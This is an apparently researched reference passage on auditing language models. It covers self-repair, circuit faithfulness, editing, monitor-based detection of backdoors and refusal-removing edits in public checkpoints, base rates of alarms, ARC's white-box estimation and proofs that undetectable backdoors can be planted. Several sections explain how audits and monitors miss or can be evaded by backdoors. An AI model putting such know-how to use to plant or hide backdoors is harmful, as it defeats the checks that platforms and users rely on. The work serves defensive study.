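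self-repair = change in the logit − change in the direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to a logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, which means the rest of the model has made up for 60% of the head's contribution.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport Honus Wagner played. They removed a layer's contribution by replacing its output with its output on other prompts. For most prompts and layers, the total effect on the model's answer was smaller than the direct effect, which excludes any change in later layers. One would expect the total effect to be at least as large, because later layers also lose information they need.

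In one example, McGrath and colleagues removed the contribution of attention layer 18, and attention layer 20 contributed more than usual. Late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the leading answer's score (its logit), lowered it less. This self-repair was strongest around the middle of the network, where it restored about 70% of the lost logit. Wang and colleagues had suspected that self-repair came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. McGrath and colleagues ruled this out as a general explanation, since their model was trained without dropout.

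Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in ordinary text too, even when they removed only one head. The repair was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes it more than made up for the loss. They attribute perhaps 30% of it to normalization, which needs no backup component. Suppose two heads each add 2 in the direction of the right word, and the rest of the residual stream adds 3 in a perpendicular direction. The stream is then (4, 3). Its length is 5, so dividing by the length gives the right word a score of 4/5, or 0.8. Without one head, the stream is (2, 3), its length is about 3.6, and the score is 0.55. The score would have fallen to 0.4 if the divisor had stayed at 5, so dividing by the shorter length made up part of the loss.

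A small change after removing a component is weak evidence that the component is unimportant, because redundancy can produce the same result. Redundancy may be why Khilar's backdoor survived after he restored the weights that had revealed it.

More recent work has found that layers also counteract one another in intact models. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) used cosine similarity to compare what neighboring layers add to the stream. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors with the same direction, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, the similarity between neighbors was typically −0.15 to −0.3 and sometimes as low as −0.4. Layers farther apart mostly did not oppose each other.

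In OLMo 7B, the pattern was absent after 5% of pretraining and visible after 21%. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed to match. They suggest that a layer adds candidate features and the next layer removes the unsuitable ones.

If so, a word that an auditor reads from one layer's output may be a candidate that never reaches the model's answer. GPT-2 was one of the two families without the pattern, and much of the early evidence for reading components individually comes from it, so that evidence may make the method look more reliable than it would be on newer models.

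### Faithfulness scores and the method of removal

Self-repair affects tests that remove a circuit's components. Tests that remove everything else have a different problem, because researchers can remove components in several reasonable ways. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven circuit studies and found that no two used the same procedure. They then rescored the GPT-2 circuit with three choices varied:

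- whether to remove whole heads or only individual connections between components
- whether to substitute an average over control prompts or the value from a single control prompt
- whether to remove components at every position in the text or spare the positions that the circuit specifies

The original score was 87%. Other combinations gave scores above 100%, meaning the circuit preferred the right name more strongly than the full model did, or below 0%, meaning it preferred the wrong name. Removing individual connections while respecting the specified positions, which Miller and colleagues consider the best match to the original hypothesis, gave a median well above 100%.

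Even the order of the arithmetic matters, as two invented prompts show.

| | Full model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Circuit as a share of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| First prompt | 4 | 2 | 50% |
| Second prompt | 1 | 2 | 200% |
| Average | 2.5 | 2 | 125% |

Dividing the average differences gives 2 / 2.5 = 80%, but averaging the per-prompt shares gives 125%. The circuit doesn't match the model on either prompt. Miller and colleagues found the same problem on a larger scale in the GPT-2 circuit, which was faithful on average but not on many individual prompts. A few prompts had scores in the tens of thousands of percent.

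The choice of method also changes the circuit's task. Every control prompt calls for a name, so averages over these prompts preserve the information that a name comes next, and the circuit only has to select the right one. If the researchers set the other components to zero instead, the circuit must also compute that a name is needed.

Miller and colleagues demonstrated this with tiny transformers compiled from a written program, so they knew the correct circuit. In one of them, one connection carries only the position of each token, which is the same for every input. Substituting its value from another input changes nothing, but setting it to zero removes information the model needs, so the connection belongs to the circuit only under the zeroing method. Three automatic search algorithms recovered the correct circuits perfectly once "correct" was defined using the same method as the search.

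Suppose an auditor looks for a refusal circuit by replacing the activations of all other components with their averages over harmful requests. Those averages preserve whatever the requests have in common, possibly including whatever makes the model refuse. The circuit could then get a high score without containing the components that determine whether the model refuses, which the auditor most wants to understand.

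### Several circuits for one behavior

A faithful circuit may also be one of several. Wang and colleagues give the example of a model with two identical circuits in parallel, either of which can produce the answer. Each scores 100% by itself, but an explanation that includes only one is incomplete.

They therefore proposed a stricter test. Remove the same set of components, K, from both the circuit and the full model, and compare what remains:

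incompleteness = |F(circuit without K) − F(model without K)|

Here F is the average logit difference. In the example, let K be the circuit in the explanation. Removing K leaves nothing in the explanation, but the full model still works without K because it has the duplicate, so the incompleteness is large.

A simpler circuit, without the backup heads, came within 0.1 of the model's average logit difference, while the full 26-head circuit was off by 0.46. The simpler circuit was therefore more faithful, but removing whole groups of heads showed that it was less complete. The full circuit was also incomplete. A search for the set of heads K whose removal would produce the highest incompleteness score found a score of 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference.

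In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) found that this also happens outside GPT-2. They enumerated the possible explanations of small networks that compute logical functions, and many different circuits reproduced the same behavior. Drori's replication showed that making a network sparse doesn't guarantee a faithful circuit either.

Components can also belong to more than one circuit. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim point out that a circuit describes what a set of weights does for one task on one kind of input, and the same weight may do something else on other inputs. Finding a harmless circuit behind a model's answers therefore does not rule out a backdoor. If the test prompts lack the trigger, the circuit need not include the components that respond to it.

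### Locating a behavior and editing it

Researchers often locate a behavior in order to change it. A common method for locating facts is causal tracing, in which researchers corrupt the subject's name in a prompt so that the model no longer gives the right answer, then restore the internal state at one layer and check whether the answer returns. If it does, that layer seems like the obvious place to edit the fact.

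Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* and found that tracing results did not help identify the best feed-forward layer for replacing a stored fact. Edits could succeed in layers other than those where tracing had located the fact.

The mushroom model suggests why. Matrix A recognizes "ledger" and matrix B produces the wrong label, so an auditor can break the rule by deleting either. A successful edit doesn't show where the model stores the rule. An edit in the right place can also fail if another component compensates or if later layers override the result, as they did in Gottesman and Geva's fine-tuned models. Knowing where a mechanism is does sometimes help guide an edit. Vigouroux and Sharkey, for example, swapped parts of the mechanisms they had isolated and made a model confuse two import statements as they intended. An auditor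 still has to test each edit by running the full model.

### Influences outside the weights

Even a complete account of every component would leave out much of what determines a deployed model's behavior, such as its instructions and tools. In Liu and Yang's experiments, which did not change GPT-6 Astra's weights, an extra paragraph in the prompt stopped the model from declining requests, and a calculator helped it find relationships that it sometimes missed without one.

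A test on short prompts, such as those in the GPT-2 circuit study, would not show how a component behaves late in a long conversation, because attention heads can copy information from any earlier position. The amount of preceding text may also affect how layers interact. In long documents, Patrawala and colleagues counted about one more correction between neighboring layers per token for every additional 1,000 tokens of preceding text.

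The software that picks each token usually divides the logits by a setting called the temperature before applying softmax. In the first toy example in this reference, "coffee", "tea" and "rain" had scores of 2, 1 and −2, which gives "rain" a probability of about 1% at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 2, its probability is about 8%. A behavior that an auditor rarely sees at one temperature may therefore be fairly common at another.

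Finally, companies often round a model's weights to save memory, so the rounded model differs slightly from the one in the original file. Suppose the stream is (1, 0.3). With the original token vectors, "tea" scores 1 and "coffee" scores 0.8 + 0.18 = 0.98. Rounding every weight to the nearest half changes the vector for "coffee" to (1, 0.5) and raises its score to 1.15, so the model predicts "coffee" instead. Real rounding is much finer, but it can still reverse a close choice between two tokens. Because the chosen token becomes part of the input for the rest of the answer, a tiny numerical difference can change the text that follows.

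## Inspections of publicly released models

Researchers who plant a backdoor know which models contain it, so they can count a detector's hits and misses, but models on a public hub come without that information. Three studies from 2025 and 2026 examined models that other people had released, and all three ran the models and read their weights.

### Directions from the weights, ranges from the traffic

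Zhong and Raghunathan's method, published at ICLR 2026, has a static step and a monitoring step. The static step takes the 20 strongest output directions of the weight difference in each matrix that writes to the residual stream. With two such matrices per layer, a 32-layer model has 1,280 directions. The static step does not reveal what any of them means.

The monitoring step runs the fine-tuned model. At each token, it computes the cosine similarity between the residual stream and every direction, and records the lowest and highest values so far for each direction. It flags any input that falls outside one of these ranges, then widens the range to include it. Suppose a direction is (0, 1) and ordinary tokens have had similarities between −0.2 and 0.3. A token whose residual stream is (3, 4) has a similarity of 4/5 = 0.8, so the monitor flags it. The range becomes −0.2 to 0.8, so the same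 input would pass the next time. The detection rates therefore apply only to the first use of a trigger.

False alarms become rarer as traffic accumulates. If n inputs arrive in random order, the last one has a 1/n chance of setting a new maximum along a given direction and a 1/n chance of setting a new minimum. For t directions, this gives

false positive rate ≤ 2t/n (approximately)

With 1,000 directions and 50,000 inputs, the limit is 4%. The measured rates were lower, presumably because an input that is extreme along one direction is often extreme along others.

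### Known backdoors and "unlearned" topics

Zhong and Raghunathan first tested the method on models with known alterations, many of them released by other groups. The backdoored models complied with harmful requests when the prompt contained a trigger. For ordinary traffic, the researchers used about 50,000 conversations from two public chat collections.

| How the backdoor was trained | Triggered completions flagged | Ordinary inputs flagged |
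|---|---|---|
| LoRA (five models) | 100% in four models, 67% in one | 0.2% to 0.4% |
| Full fine-tuning (three types of trigger) | 93% to 100% | About 0.6% |
| Reinforcement learning (five models) | 99.8% on average | 0.7% |

The paper reports a detection range of 93% to 100%, which leaves out the LoRA model at 67%. Any of three words activated that model's backdoor, and two of them, "2024" and "OpenAI", were common in the ordinary traffic. Zhong and Raghunathan think the monitor therefore learned to treat them as normal. But detection rose only to 70% on a similar model they trained with rarer trigger words, so common words are probably not the whole explanation. The second model was somewhat incoherent, which makes the comparison less clear.

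The results for full fine-tuning also depended on the quality of the test models. An earlier set of models, trained on worse data, produced incoherent text, and the monitor flagged 56% to 99% of their triggered completions, depending on the type of trigger.

The method also detected questions about topics that developers had tried to make a model forget, a process called unlearning. It flagged 95.42% of completions on such topics in a model trained to block harmful content and 91% in one trained to forget Harry Potter. In Zephyr-RMU, which had unlearned hazardous biology and hacking, it flagged only 36%. The false positive rate was at most 1.8%.

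Unlearning had suppressed much of this knowledge in Zephyr-RMU without removing it. The model's accuracy on a biology test had fallen from 63.7% to 31.2% after unlearning. When Zhong and Raghunathan canceled the flagged directions as the model ran, accuracy rose to 56.2%, recovering 77% of the loss. The Harry Potter model was harder to restore, and in one example it still named the wrong author.

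### OLMo, Qwen and Llama

Zhong and Raghunathan then examined OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, three popular chat models that nobody had altered for an experiment. They ran each model on a million conversations and collected those with the highest and lowest similarity to each direction. GPT-5.1 described in at most ten words what ten conversations at each extreme had in common. The researchers searched these descriptions for keywords. The table shows how many of each model's roughly 1,000 to 1,200 directions matched.

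| Keyword | OLMo | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 16 | 61 | 67 |
| Math or formula | 15 | 23 | 64 |
| Emoji | 1 | 26 | 2 |
| Politics or political | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Midjourney (an image generator) | 3 | 5 | 1 |

Some of these differences matched the models' behavior. On 50 prompts where emoji would be appropriate, Qwen used them in 50% of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. Zhong and Raghunathan believe nobody had documented Qwen's preference before. Small counts of directions seem to be a poor guide to behavior, since OLMo had fewer emoji directions than Llama but used emoji far more often. On competition mathematics problems, Qwen and Llama used the word "first" in 77% and 70% of their answers, compared with 30% for OLMo, which suggests that Qwen and Llama more often work in steps without being asked.

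The evidence about politics is weaker. The paper prints four of Qwen's political descriptions. One mentions "Mostly Chinese political essays", but another reads "Conversations about programming, algorithms, and one historical political incident." Qwen does reflect the Chinese government's position on Taiwan, but these descriptions alone would not have been enough to show that.

OLMo's developers publish its training data, so the researchers could check some findings against it. About 0.1% of the fine-tuning examples they sampled concerned Midjourney, which confirms that surprising result. Political content made up 2% to 4% of the examples but produced no directions, while refusals made up about 1% or less and produced 16. Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that training data on a subject may not be enough to change a model's behavior. If so, an auditor can't use the number of directions to estimate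 what a model was trained on.

The method can find only what occurs in the traffic. If no conversation contains a backdoor's trigger, no example will reveal what the backdoor's direction does, however prominent that direction is in the weights. That no backdoor was reported in these three models is therefore weak evidence that they have none. The method did give a useful clue about the altered Harry Potter model, where 94 of the extreme conversations mentioned Harry Potter, compared with at most four in each of five other models.

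### Models edited to stop refusing

Some altered models are easy to find because their makers advertise the change. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that in July 2026 Hugging Face had more than 6,500 models with tags such as "uncensored" or "abliterated", which mean that someone edited the weights to remove refusals. Hurtado (2026), in *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?*, tested whether a platform could detect such edits without the tags.

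The audit compares each model with a trusted reference, usually its base model, and combines two measurements. The first requires running the model on 500 harmful prompts and 500 harmless ones on similar topics. In the reference model, the average difference between the two sets' internal states defines a refusal direction at each layer. The gap is how much further the harmful prompts lie along that direction, averaged over the middle third of the layers:

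ρ = gap(suspect) / gap(reference)

The ratio ρ is near 1 for an intact model. If the reference has a gap of 6 and the suspect has a gap of 0.6, ρ is 0.1, which suggests that the refusal mechanism is mostly gone.

The second measurement is static. It is the share of a weight difference's squared size that lies in its strongest direction, averaged over the matrices that write to the residual stream in the same layers:

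E = σ₁² / (σ₁² + σ₂² + …)

An edit that removes one direction from a matrix gives a value near 1. Hurtado converts −ρ and E to standard scores and adds them.

The test set contained 57 models that a separate guard language model had classified as uncensored and 37 harmless variants from the same model families. The combined score had an AUC of 0.95, compared with 0.84 for ρ alone and 0.90 for E alone. With the threshold set on the same models, it detected 53 of the 57 and wrongly flagged five of the 37. When Hurtado set the threshold on other model families, the detection rate was 90% and the false positive rate was 11% (95% confidence interval 3% to 22%).

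The five false positives were three of the 26 ordinary fine-tunes and two of the nine merges, which combine the weights of several models. Hurtado writes that false positives are concentrated in merges, but a difference at least this large would occur by chance more than a third of the time. The false positive rate may also be higher than 11% on a real hub, because E is high for any change dominated by one direction, even if the change makes a model safer. A model that Hurtado modified to refuse more often had an E of 1.0, the maximum, and the harmless test set contained no such models.

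### Two language models audit 103 checkpoints

Both methods above measure properties chosen in advance. *Lazare, veni foras* (2026) instead describes audits in which a language model chose what to examine. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each reviewed the same 103 public checkpoints once. These included pretrained models, instruction-tuned models and distilled models, which are trained to imitate another model. The auditors could inspect a checkpoint's weights and run it, but had no other checkpoint to compare it with.

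| Verdict on the 103 checkpoints | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 1 | 2 |
| Clean | 0 | 96 |
| No verdict | 102 | 5 |

If none of these checkpoints had a backdoor, the false positive rates were about 1% and 2%. But Astra never gave a checkpoint a clean verdict, so a platform that required one before publishing would have published none of them. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) similarly concludes that its forensic results support triage but not the general approval of models as clean.

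Opus gave more verdicts, but its clean verdicts are weak evidence. In the same study, it gave clean verdicts to 93% of the unaltered checkpoints and 41% (47 of 114) of the checkpoints that the researchers had backdoored. If a model had a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing such a backdoor before the audit, a clean verdict would lower that chance only to about 1 in 2,300.

Astra's lack of a verdict may still be informative. According to Bulut's summary of the study, Astra flagged 73% of the backdoored checkpoints, compared with 56% for Opus. A platform that passed every checkpoint Astra did not flag would therefore catch more backdoors than it would with Opus, at about the same false positive rate, but it would be approving models that Astra had not approved.

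### How many alarms would be right

The usefulness of an alarm depends on how common backdoors are. Let p be the share of models with a backdoor, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate. The share of alarms that are right is

dp / (dp + f(1 − p))

The table below uses the rates from Bulut's test of a language model that reads weights: a detection rate (d) of 85% and a false alarm rate (f) of 2.2%. If 1 model in 1,000 has a backdoor, the share of alarms that are right is 0.00085 / (0.00085 + 0.02198), or only about 4%.

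| Share of models with a backdoor | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 81% |
| 1 in 100 | 28% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.4% |

The false positive rate is estimated from seven errors in 320 models, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.9% to 4.5%. If 1 in 1,000 models has a backdoor, anywhere from 2% to 9% of alarms could therefore be correct, even if the detection rate is exactly right.

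For half of the alarms to be right at that base rate, the false positive rate would have to be below 0.085%. Showing this with 95% confidence would require testing about 3,500 clean models without a false alarm. The largest set of public models in the studies described here, Liu and Zhang's 840 image adapters, is much too small for such a test.

Adding a second test helps more than slightly improving the first. If every flagged model went through another test with the same error rates, and the two tests' errors were independent, about 60% of the models flagged by both would have a backdoor, but the pair would catch only 72% of the backdoors. Two tests that use the same weight difference would probably share many errors, so it makes sense for the second test to run the model.

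Nobody knows what fraction of public models have backdoors in their trained weights. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face, which found five malicious ones. The harm came from data appended to the model files and from chat templates, which format a user's messages for the model. The scan did not measure how common backdoors in the weights are. If they were equally rare, a detector with a false positive rate of 2.2% would raise about 72,000 false alarms to find four or five backdoored models.

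Models edited to remove refusals are far more common. The 6,500 tagged models would be about 1 in 500 of the repositories that Düzgün counted a few months later. But if a platform applied Hurtado's audit to a collection with that share of edited models, less than 2% of the models it flagged would actually have been edited. Searching for the tags would take less computation and be more accurate, so the audit is mainly useful for models whose makers have not disclosed the edit.

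### Alarms that nobody can confirm

An auditor can check an alarm about refusals by sending the model harmful requests. Hurtado labeled models this way, and a second guard from another developer agreed with the first on 55 of 59 models. But Hurtado excluded 14 models that continued to refuse, so the test leaves out some of the ambiguous cases that a platform would have to judge.

Auditors have no equivalent check for a backdoor unless they find the trigger. The 103 checkpoints in *Lazare, veni foras* were considered clean only because the researchers had not edited them. The three alarms were probably mistakes, but further testing can't prove that a model has no backdoor. Liu and Zhang likewise treated the public adapters as harmless without knowing that they were. If a few of these models contain backdoors, the published false positive rates are slightly too high, and some apparent false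 alarms were correct.

A working trigger would show that the behavior exists, but not that anyone intended it, because ordinary training can also produce accidental triggers, known as natural trojans. Malware is easier to judge because an analyst can read the malicious code and see what it does.

Zhong and Raghunathan recommend checking a suspected change mainly by observing the model's behavior, as they did with Qwen's use of emoji. This works for habits that appear in ordinary use. For rarer behavior, published training data is the best alternative, but they could check it for only one of the three chat models they examined, OLMo.

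### Dependence on the base model

The need for a reference model also limits which public models an auditor can examine. Zhong and Raghunathan tested their method on the fine-tuned weights alone, without subtracting the base weights. At a false positive rate of about 10%, the monitor still flagged every triggered completion in two of the five models backdoored through reinforcement learning. In the other three it flagged only 45%, 43% and 7%, the last of which is no better than chance.

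The reference doesn't always have to be the exact parent. Hurtado compared an edited Qwen3 chat model with the original pretrained model instead of the unedited chat model. E fell from 1.0 to 0.77, which was still high enough to detect the edit. However, the uploader can't be allowed to choose the reference, because a tampered reference makes the audit worthless. Hurtado recommends accepting only references whose origin the platform can verify, such as files with a publisher's digital signature. According to both studies, a developer who knows the method can evade it.

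Even a trustworthy comparison reveals only what changed after the reference model. If the base model already has a backdoor and fine-tuning doesn't change it, the backdoor's weights are the same in both models and cancel out in the subtraction. The inspections of OLMo, Qwen and Llama compared chat models with their own pretrained versions, so they could reveal the effects of instruction tuning but not what the models had learned in pretraining.

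## What can be proved or estimated from weights, and what cannot

A mathematical argument about a model's weights can cover every input at once. Testing covers only some inputs, so it can't prove that a model has no backdoor. Researchers have proved statements that hold for every input to tiny transformers, and have estimated the outputs of somewhat larger networks without running them. Other theorems show limits on what any auditor can learn from weights, but their assumptions don't fit every audit.

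### Proving that a small transformer works

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues trained 151 transformers to output the largest of four integers between 0 and 63 (*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, 2024). Each model had one attention head and no feed-forward layer. There are only 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs, so a computer can try them all. Doing so proves that the models are 99.92% accurate on average, but each extra integer in the list would multiply the work by at least 64.

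A proof that needs less computation starts from an explanation of how the model works. Gross and colleagues found that the head attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Its attention to a number grows by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of 1. For the input 5, 9, 7, 8, it gives about 72% of its attention to 9, 21% to 8, 6% to 7 and less than 1% to 5.

Since the head takes a weighted average, the proof can skip most combinations of smaller numbers. Roughly speaking, if the model is right on simpler inputs such as 5, 9, 5, 8 and 7, 9, 7, 8, it must also be right on 5, 9, 7, 8. Checking only these simpler inputs takes about one four-millionth of the computation and still proves an average accuracy of 95.3%. Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies in all, including these:

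| Proof strategy | Approximate number of operations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only the simpler inputs | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also bound parts of the model separately | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without a correction for shared variables | 2 million | 34.9% |
| Approximate the direct path from input to output, with a crude error bound | 2 million | 0.0003% |

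The proofs that need the least computation are weak because they use the worst case for each part separately. Suppose one part contributes y to the right answer's score and another contributes 10 − y, where y is between 0 and 10, so the total is always 10. Adding the separate minimums guarantees only a total of at least 0, because the first minimum occurs at y = 0 and the second at y = 10. The correction in the table moves most of the shared dependence into one part before taking the minimums.

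Approximation errors cause a similar problem. If 100 components each have an error of 0.1 in a random direction, the errors typically add up to about 1, but a proof has to allow for the worst case, which is 10. Gross and colleagues consider this the main obstacle to larger proofs, because there may be no short explanation of why the errors cancel.

Ordinary faithfulness scores depend on how researchers replace the components outside a circuit. Compact proofs avoid this weakness by assuming the most damaging values for everything the explanation leaves out. Among proofs that required similar amounts of computation, Gross and colleagues got better bounds for models that matched the explanation more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore recommends the method as a general test of explanations, regardless of how researchers found them, and cites two later studies that used it.

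A proof of high average accuracy doesn't rule out a backdoor. The 95.3% bound allows wrong answers on up to about 787,000 inputs, and an attacker needs only one. The proof also requires a precise definition of a right answer, which is easy to write when the task is finding the largest of four numbers, but not when a chatbot is giving advice.

### Estimating a neuron's output without sampling

The Alignment Research Center is pursuing estimates instead of proofs. This lets it assume that unexplained errors mostly cancel, so an estimate may work where a proof's bound would be useless.

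Suppose the neuron's input z follows the standard normal distribution, a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The neuron outputs ReLU(z), which is z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. Averaging 10,000 random samples would estimate the mean output with a typical error of about 0.006. Calculus gives the exact answer:

mean of ReLU(z) = ∫₀^∞ z φ(z) dz = 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.40

Here φ(z) is the height of the bell curve at z.

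The advantage is greater for rare events. Suppose the neuron does something harmful only when z exceeds 5, which has a probability of about 2.9 in 10 million. A million random samples have a 75% chance of containing no such case, and a tester would then estimate the probability as zero. Estimating it to within about 10% would take roughly 350 million samples, but the formula for the bell curve gives the probability immediately.

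### Following a distribution through the layers

A network combines many neurons, so the method has to track how their outputs vary together. Let x₁ and x₂ be independent standard normal inputs to a layer with two neurons:

z₁ = x₁

z₂ = 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂

z₁ and z₂ are both standard normal, with a covariance of 0.6. After ReLU, each has a mean of 0.40 and a variance of 0.34, and their covariance is 0.18. The calculation so far is exact apart from rounding.

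Suppose a neuron in the next layer adds the two outputs. The sum has a mean of 0.80 and a variance of 0.34 + 0.34 + 2 × 0.18 = 1.04. The simplest next step is to assume that the sum also follows a bell curve. That curve gives a 22% chance of a negative value, which is impossible for a sum of two ReLU outputs. As a result, the estimated mean after the next ReLU is 0.92 instead of the true 0.80.

The assumption is better in wide networks with random weights, where each neuron adds up hundreds of weakly related outputs and the sum is close to a bell curve. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, also correct for the remaining differences. They use cumulants, a series of statistics that starts with means and covariances. The third and higher cumulants are zero for a bell curve, so they measure departures from one.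 The method has four steps:

1. Write down the cumulants of the input, choosing a maximum order K to track.
2. At each weight matrix, calculate how the matrix transforms the cumulants.
3. At each ReLU, approximate the function by a polynomial and use it to estimate the new cumulants up to order K.
4. Repeat for every layer and report the estimated mean of the output.

Cumulant tracking is static analysis because no input passes through the network. Tracking more cumulants usually improves the estimate but takes more computation and memory. A layer of 256 neurons has 256³, or about 16.8 million, third-order cumulants, although Wu and colleagues found a more compact way to store them.

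### Results against sampling

In 2025, the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* set the goal of matching random sampling while using the same amount of compute. The center conjectures that this is possible for any network architecture if the estimator also receives a suitable explanation of the network's structure. The explanation could be as large as the network and no easier for a person to understand. By 2025, the center had matched sampling on several mathematical problems with random inputs and in experiments with random feed-forward networks.

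In a 2026 paper, Wu and colleagues proved that, for random networks of a fixed depth, their method needs less time than sampling to reach the same error, by a factor proportional to the network's width. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but their experiments used ReLU. At a width of 256, the best versions of the method beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, the versions that tracked cumulants up to the fourth order did worse than sampling.

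To test rare events, Wu and colleagues made the last neurons output 1 if their input exceeded 3 and 0 otherwise. They gave the new method about as much computation as 5,695 samples require. With that many samples, sampling is worse than guessing zero for probabilities below about 1 in 5,695. The new method's error was under 30% for probabilities 100 times lower, about 1 in 570,000.

These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* acknowledges that the current software is often slower than sampling because the researchers haven't optimized it.

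### Trained networks

None of these results covers a fully trained network, which is what an auditor has. Training can create relationships among neurons that means and covariances miss. Suppose three neurons each output 1 or −1 with equal probability, and their product is always 1. Every pair is uncorrelated, so an estimator that tracks only means and covariances would treat the neurons as independent and estimate a 1/8 chance that all three output 1, when the true chance is 1/4. A trained network may have relationships like this among many more neurons, and tracking every combination would be impractical.

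Errors of this kind can be very large for rare events. *Competing with sampling* gives the example of a catastrophe that requires three conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸, which would take about 10¹⁸ samples to measure directly, whereas about 3 million samples are enough to estimate the three separate probabilities. But if one trigger causes all three conditions, the true probability is one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate. An auditor would therefore need good evidence that the conditions are independent, since a backdoor could link them.

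*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), points out that deception could arise from the way neurons interact, much as the mushroom-labeling rule arose from two matrices. It proposes dividing the model into parts that are simple and independent of one another. ARC hopes to find the structure that links these parts by monitoring training and recording each new structure as it forms. The researcher says that ARC does not yet fully understand a single nontrivial example of this.

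Real inputs are another difficulty because no formula describes what people type into a chatbot. The center is willing to learn about these inputs from samples, since nobody has optimized them to fool an auditor. However, it doesn't want the analysis of the model to rely on sampling.

The Alignment Research Center has also asked outsiders for help. Its *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* offered at least $100,000 in prizes for better estimates on random networks, and described trained networks as challenging "even for tiny models". According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the second phase used networks 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep, and submissions closed on October 17, 2026. The center's executive director calls the whole program an "ambitious bet" in *Returning to ARC*.

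### Rare outputs of language models

For trained language models, the available methods still run the model. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tested such methods on transformers with one, two and four layers. The methods estimated how often a particular token would be the model's top prediction on random sequences of tokens, such as Spanish words or fragments of code. The true probabilities, measured with 4.3 billion samples, ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion. Each method could run the model only 65,536 times.

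Importance sampling was the most accurate. It draws inputs from a distribution q that makes the rare output more common, then corrects for the change:

estimate = average of [p(x)/q(x)] × [1 if x produces the output, otherwise 0]

Here p(x) is the original probability of input x. In the single-neuron example, an auditor could draw z from a bell curve centered on 5. About half the samples would then exceed 5, and each would get a very small weight.

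Importance sampling works only if the search finds inputs that produce the rare output. If it never finds a backdoor's trigger, the estimate is zero. Wu and Hilton therefore also tried extrapolation, which doesn't require seeing the event. Their main version splits the model's final internal vector into two uncorrelated parts and treats them as independent. Recombining parts from different samples turns n samples into n² artificial ones. This was less accurate than importance sampling but more accurate than ordinary sampling.

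*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a scoring rule for such estimates that reflects the consequences of errors, since an underestimate can hide a real failure and an overestimate can waste an auditor's time. Its estimation method breaks a rare event into a chain of more likely steps. For example, an event with a probability of 1 in 100 million could consist of eight steps, each with a probability of 1 in 10.

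### Why exact verification is hard

An auditor might want to know for certain whether any input can make a network's output reach 1. For a ReLU network, this is easy to answer once we know which neurons are active, because the network is then a linear function. But a network with 300 neurons has up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, combinations of active and inactive neurons.

Cleverer methods can rule out many combinations at once, but probably not in every case, because ReLU networks can express logic puzzles. Let a, b and c be inputs that are 1 for true and 0 for false. The following expression is 1 if at least one of them is true and 0 otherwise:

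1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c)

To use "not a" in a condition, replace a with 1 − a. If a puzzle has m such conditions with values C₁ to Cₘ, one more neuron checks whether they all hold:

ReLU(C₁ + … + Cₘ − (m − 1))

The network's output is 1 only when the input is a solution to the puzzle. A fast method for checking whether such a network's output ever reaches 1 would therefore also be a fast way to check whether any puzzle of this kind has a solution. Checking whether a solution exists is an NP-complete problem, and most computer scientists believe that no algorithm solves all cases of it efficiently.

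This describes the hardest cases, so a particular network may still be easy to verify. According to Gross and colleagues, most research on formal verification has proved narrower properties, for example that small changes to one input don't change the answer. Many of the methods used in this research replace the exact question with a simpler one that gives looser bounds.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

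Cryptography gives a stronger negative result, because it concerns models that someone has deliberately made hard to inspect. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that a malicious developer can give any classifier a backdoor that no efficient tester can find by running it. For certain simple networks, the backdoor remains undetectable even if the auditor has all the weights and the training data. These proofs assume, as modern encryption does, that certain problems are too hard for any practical computer, which seems likely but has not been proved.

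"Undetectable" means no efficient test can distinguish backdoored models from clean ones noticeably better than guessing. An efficient test could do better only by breaking the cryptographic assumption. Khilar lists later results that extend undetectability to larger image classifiers and, for one class of deep networks, to auditors with unlimited computing power. These results also limit trigger recovery, since an auditor who could find and confirm a trigger would have detected the backdoor.

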